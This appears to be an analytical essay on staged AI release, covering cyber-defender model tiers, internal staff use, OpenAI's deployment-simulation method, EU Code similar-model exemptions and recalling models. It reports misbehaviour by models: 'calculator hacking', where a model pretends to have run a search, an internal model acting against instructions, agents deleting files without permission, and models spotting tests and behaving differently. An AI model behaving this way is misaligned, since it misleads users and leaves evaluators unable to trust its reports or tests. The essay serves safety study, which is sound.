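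OpenAI had set up the tiers by August, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters that apply to other customers. Daybreak Red offered an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work in testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer of the riskier requests that both attackers and defenders might make, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

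OpenAI's controls on these customers include identity verification, account security measures, monitoring and limits on approved uses, according to SecurityBrief UK. If a tester's account started attacking a hospital, OpenAI would have the account holder's name, a record of what the model did, and a chance to stop before giving the model to anyone else.

These early users can reveal abilities that OpenAI's own tests missed, accidents in which the model attacks the wrong system, and stolen accounts. They reveal much less about criminals, because the checks are meant to keep criminals out.

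Suppose that one person in 10,000 would use such a model for a serious attack. The chance that a random group of 500 people includes at least one attacker is then only 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and identity checks should lower it further. So we would expect no misuse in the first stage even if the model were unsafe for OpenAI to sell to everyone, and seeing none is only weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

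The group also changes as it grows. OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and use them in their work for customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, these partners know their customers' systems and can judge which flaws matter. That is a sensible reason to involve them, but OpenAI may know very little about those customers, even if it knows the partners well.

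It also matters whether a developer sets conditions for moving to the next stage or just a timetable. CNA reports OpenAI's timetable for GPT-6 Cyber but no finding that would stop the expansion. OpenAI took longer with the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it introduced in August and made available to every Red customer only on 5 November. It may have been waiting for evidence or short of staff to approve applications.

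Google DeepMind normally assesses a new model against its danger thresholds before the first external release. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body considers the remaining risk acceptable. DeepMind could therefore have usage evidence when it makes its first full assessment. But someone has to judge that the early release is safe without the results of that assessment.

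### Learning from staff

A developer's employees usually use a model for real work before customers get it, and this can show the model's abilities more convincingly than a benchmark. OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber before its release to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. CNA reports that the model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were new.

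Internal use can also reveal how a model behaves over long tasks. OpenAI, for example, paused an internal model that had acted against its instructions. Developers can respond to such findings before launch, so internal deployment is the most direct answer to the argument that evidence from real usage arrives too late to hold back a release.

But employees are not representative of the public. They are mostly technical people with jobs to lose, and they know the company is watching. They can discover that a coding agent deletes files without permission, but probably not how the model treats a lonely fifteen-year-old or what a fraud gang would do with it.

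Internal use can also be dangerous, because a model could sabotage its developer's research before any customer uses it. DeepMind therefore requires a review before high-risk internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for automated research or stealth. For the misuse thresholds, such as cyberattack, it requires this kind of review only for external release, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to manage the risk of misuse by its own staff.

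### Replaying old conversations on a new model

OpenAI has a cleverer way to use evidence from past customers. It takes real conversations with an existing model, deletes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI introduced an early form of this in December 2025 as "production evaluations". Its successor is called deployment simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

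1. Sample recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of behaviours to measure, fix a grading method for each, and estimate how common each one is.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the estimates.

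In the fourth step, researchers use conversations with real customers to revise a list of 20 behaviours before they release the model. The behaviours include producing sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules and lying about having used a tool. This step is close to what a framework would need to escape the timing problem, but the list isn't the Preparedness Framework's.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right.

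They also measured how far each estimated rate was from the real one, as a ratio:

error = max(estimated rate ÷ real rate, real rate ÷ estimated rate)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, where 1 is perfect. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, estimates of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 both have an error of 1.5.

The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers estimated 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the estimate. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

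A simpler way to predict a new model's behaviour is to assume it will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed substantially. Those categories matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

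Williams and colleagues finalized their GPT-5.4 estimates before looking at the real results, but they had updated their method after the model came out, so these weren't quite forecasts either. Their results for earlier models were entirely retrospective, including the finding that an audit would have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

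One result suggests that old conversations can still be of some use for judging new models, because users' conversations didn't change too much from one model to the next. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations to separate errors caused by those changes from errors caused by differences between the test set-up and the real product. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up differences, which engineers can fix. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5.

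Replaying conversations also helps prevent models from recognising that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the research, warns that models can detect tests and behave differently as a result. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests.

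#### Agents and rare failures

AI agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past responses and read-only connections to outside services. When a third model compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

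The researchers used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories, but OpenAI still released it 49 days after its predecessor. That may have been reasonable, since slightly more frequent misbehaviour isn't catastrophic and the company may have added safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour that would have stopped the launch. It says it has used the method to inform safeguards and "deployment decisions", though it doesn't name a release that it delayed.

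The method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Consider a failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. The probability of seeing it at least once in a replay of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or less than one in ten. If customers had a billion conversations a week, the same failure would happen to about a hundred of them every week. A framework that worries about a single engineered pandemic needs other tests.

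Privacy rules and technical limits leave other gaps. The main study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data. Someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat. The study also excluded the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex.

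Simulating a single reply can also miss harms that develop over many. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't improve its estimates much, but it was measuring behaviours that show up in one reply. DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerns what happens "over the course of interactions", and emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop.

New abilities are the hardest problem for this method, because people ask a model for what they think it can do. If an old model couldn't operate a bank's website, hardly anyone will have asked it to move their savings, so replaying old conversations won't show how the new model handles that request. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do. New tools create the same problem even if the model itself is no smarter.

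Outsiders can try a weaker version of the test with public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and got an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. With the WildChat data, they could pick the better-behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time. But OpenAI points out that people who agreed to share their chats may not have included the most sensitive ones, and that AI use has changed since the chats were collected.

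### Lighter checks for similar models

The EU Code lets an older model's record count in favour of a newer one. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as cyberattack, if it meets three conditions. These appear in the Code's appendices, which *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reproduces:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
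- The new model scores no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks. Minor improvements don't count if they don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could be reasonably foreseen to increase the risk materially, including in how the model tends to behave or what tools it can use.

If a model qualifies for a risk, its developer doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to it after release for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the model's safety report every six months. OpenAI has adopted this exemption from updates in its compliance document. According to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a similar model also doesn't need outside testing, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says its developer may not have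 to publish summaries.

Much depends on how safe the reference model is. It must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code presumes if the developer made it. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

For a model from before July 2025, a lack of bad news can be most of the evidence that it is safe. That is reasonable for common, visible harms, since millions of people would probably have run into them. It is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, as any clean usage record is, and its strength depends on how hard the developer has looked for problems. The exemption then reduces scrutiny, because fewer outsiders get access to the new model.

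The benchmarks are also a weak point. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o might well have scored about the same as its predecessor on quick tests of ability, since the difference was in how the model tended to behave. The third condition covers such a difference only if the developer knows about it, and OpenAI didn't find out until customers had the update.

Small changes could also add up. A developer might use each new model as the reference for the next, if it had completed the full assessment for each. If every model were 2 per cent better at some dangerous task than the last, the tenth would be about 20 per cent better than the first (1.02⁹ ≈ 1.20), even if no single step looked important. Good full assessments should catch this, and developers must allow a margin for uncertainty.

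The rule is less alarming for the biggest launches. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and its predecessor High, so it could hardly claim that the two were similar in cyberattack capability. The exemption is better suited to minor updates and cheaper versions of existing models, where evidence from the old model's users is most likely to apply to the new one. Under a comparable rule, DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if that version has materially better abilities that could undermine its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable.

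Usage evidence can also count against a model under the Code. If events gave good reason to think a reference model unsafe, the model would lose its reference status, and the Code sets a deadline for the developer to deal with newer models that relied on it. An incident with last year's model could therefore bring back checks on this year's, even if no new risk were added to any list.

### Taking a model back

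Finally, evidence that arrives after a release can lead a developer to reverse it. Under the EU Code, a developer whose model turns out to pose unacceptable risks must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. DeepMind can revise its case for a model's safety after monitoring how people use the model, and sends material changes back to the body that reviews such cases.

Restricting a model is often easier than withdrawing it. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters for GPT-5.6 Sol are separate from the model, so OpenAI can remove them for approved defenders and could presumably tighten them for everyone else without retraining the model.

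Withdrawing a model works best when the harm is obvious and ends once the model is withdrawn, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back within days. It works badly when people can keep what they got from the model. If attackers had used GPT-6 Cyber to make working exploits for those 588 new Linux flaws, and OpenAI had shut the model down a week later, the exploits would still have worked on every computer whose owner hadn't installed a fix. Withdrawal is also disruptive once other companies have built a model into their products, since their customers may lose a security service overnight.

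None of this is possible once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run on their own computers. The developer can't recall the copies, close an account or add a filter. Google DeepMind warns that publishing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. The developer also loses most of its evidence, because it has no logs of how people use the copies. It can still search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, as the EU Code suggests, but it can do little about what it finds.

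So usage evidence matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, and the developer can gather some by first offering the model through its own service. The Code gives this as an example of staging. If six months of monitoring showed that thousands of people were trying to use the model for fraud, the developer could decide not to publish the weights.

Even that evidence would understate the danger, because it comes from a model with its filters on and its developer monitoring use. Once people have the weights, they can train out the refusals and use the model unobserved. A trial without filters would be closer to those conditions, but no responsible developer would offer one to the general public, and vetted testers aren't the people the developer needs to worry about.

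When one company publishes a model, it can also weaken the checks on other companies' models. DeepMind may consider, when judging whether a release is safe enough, whether the public already has access to similarly capable models with few safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. The EU Code exempts a model from its security requirements if anyone can download a more capable one. If evidence later showed that the downloadable model was doing serious harm, nobody could take it back, and other developers could still cite it as a reason to protect their own models less.
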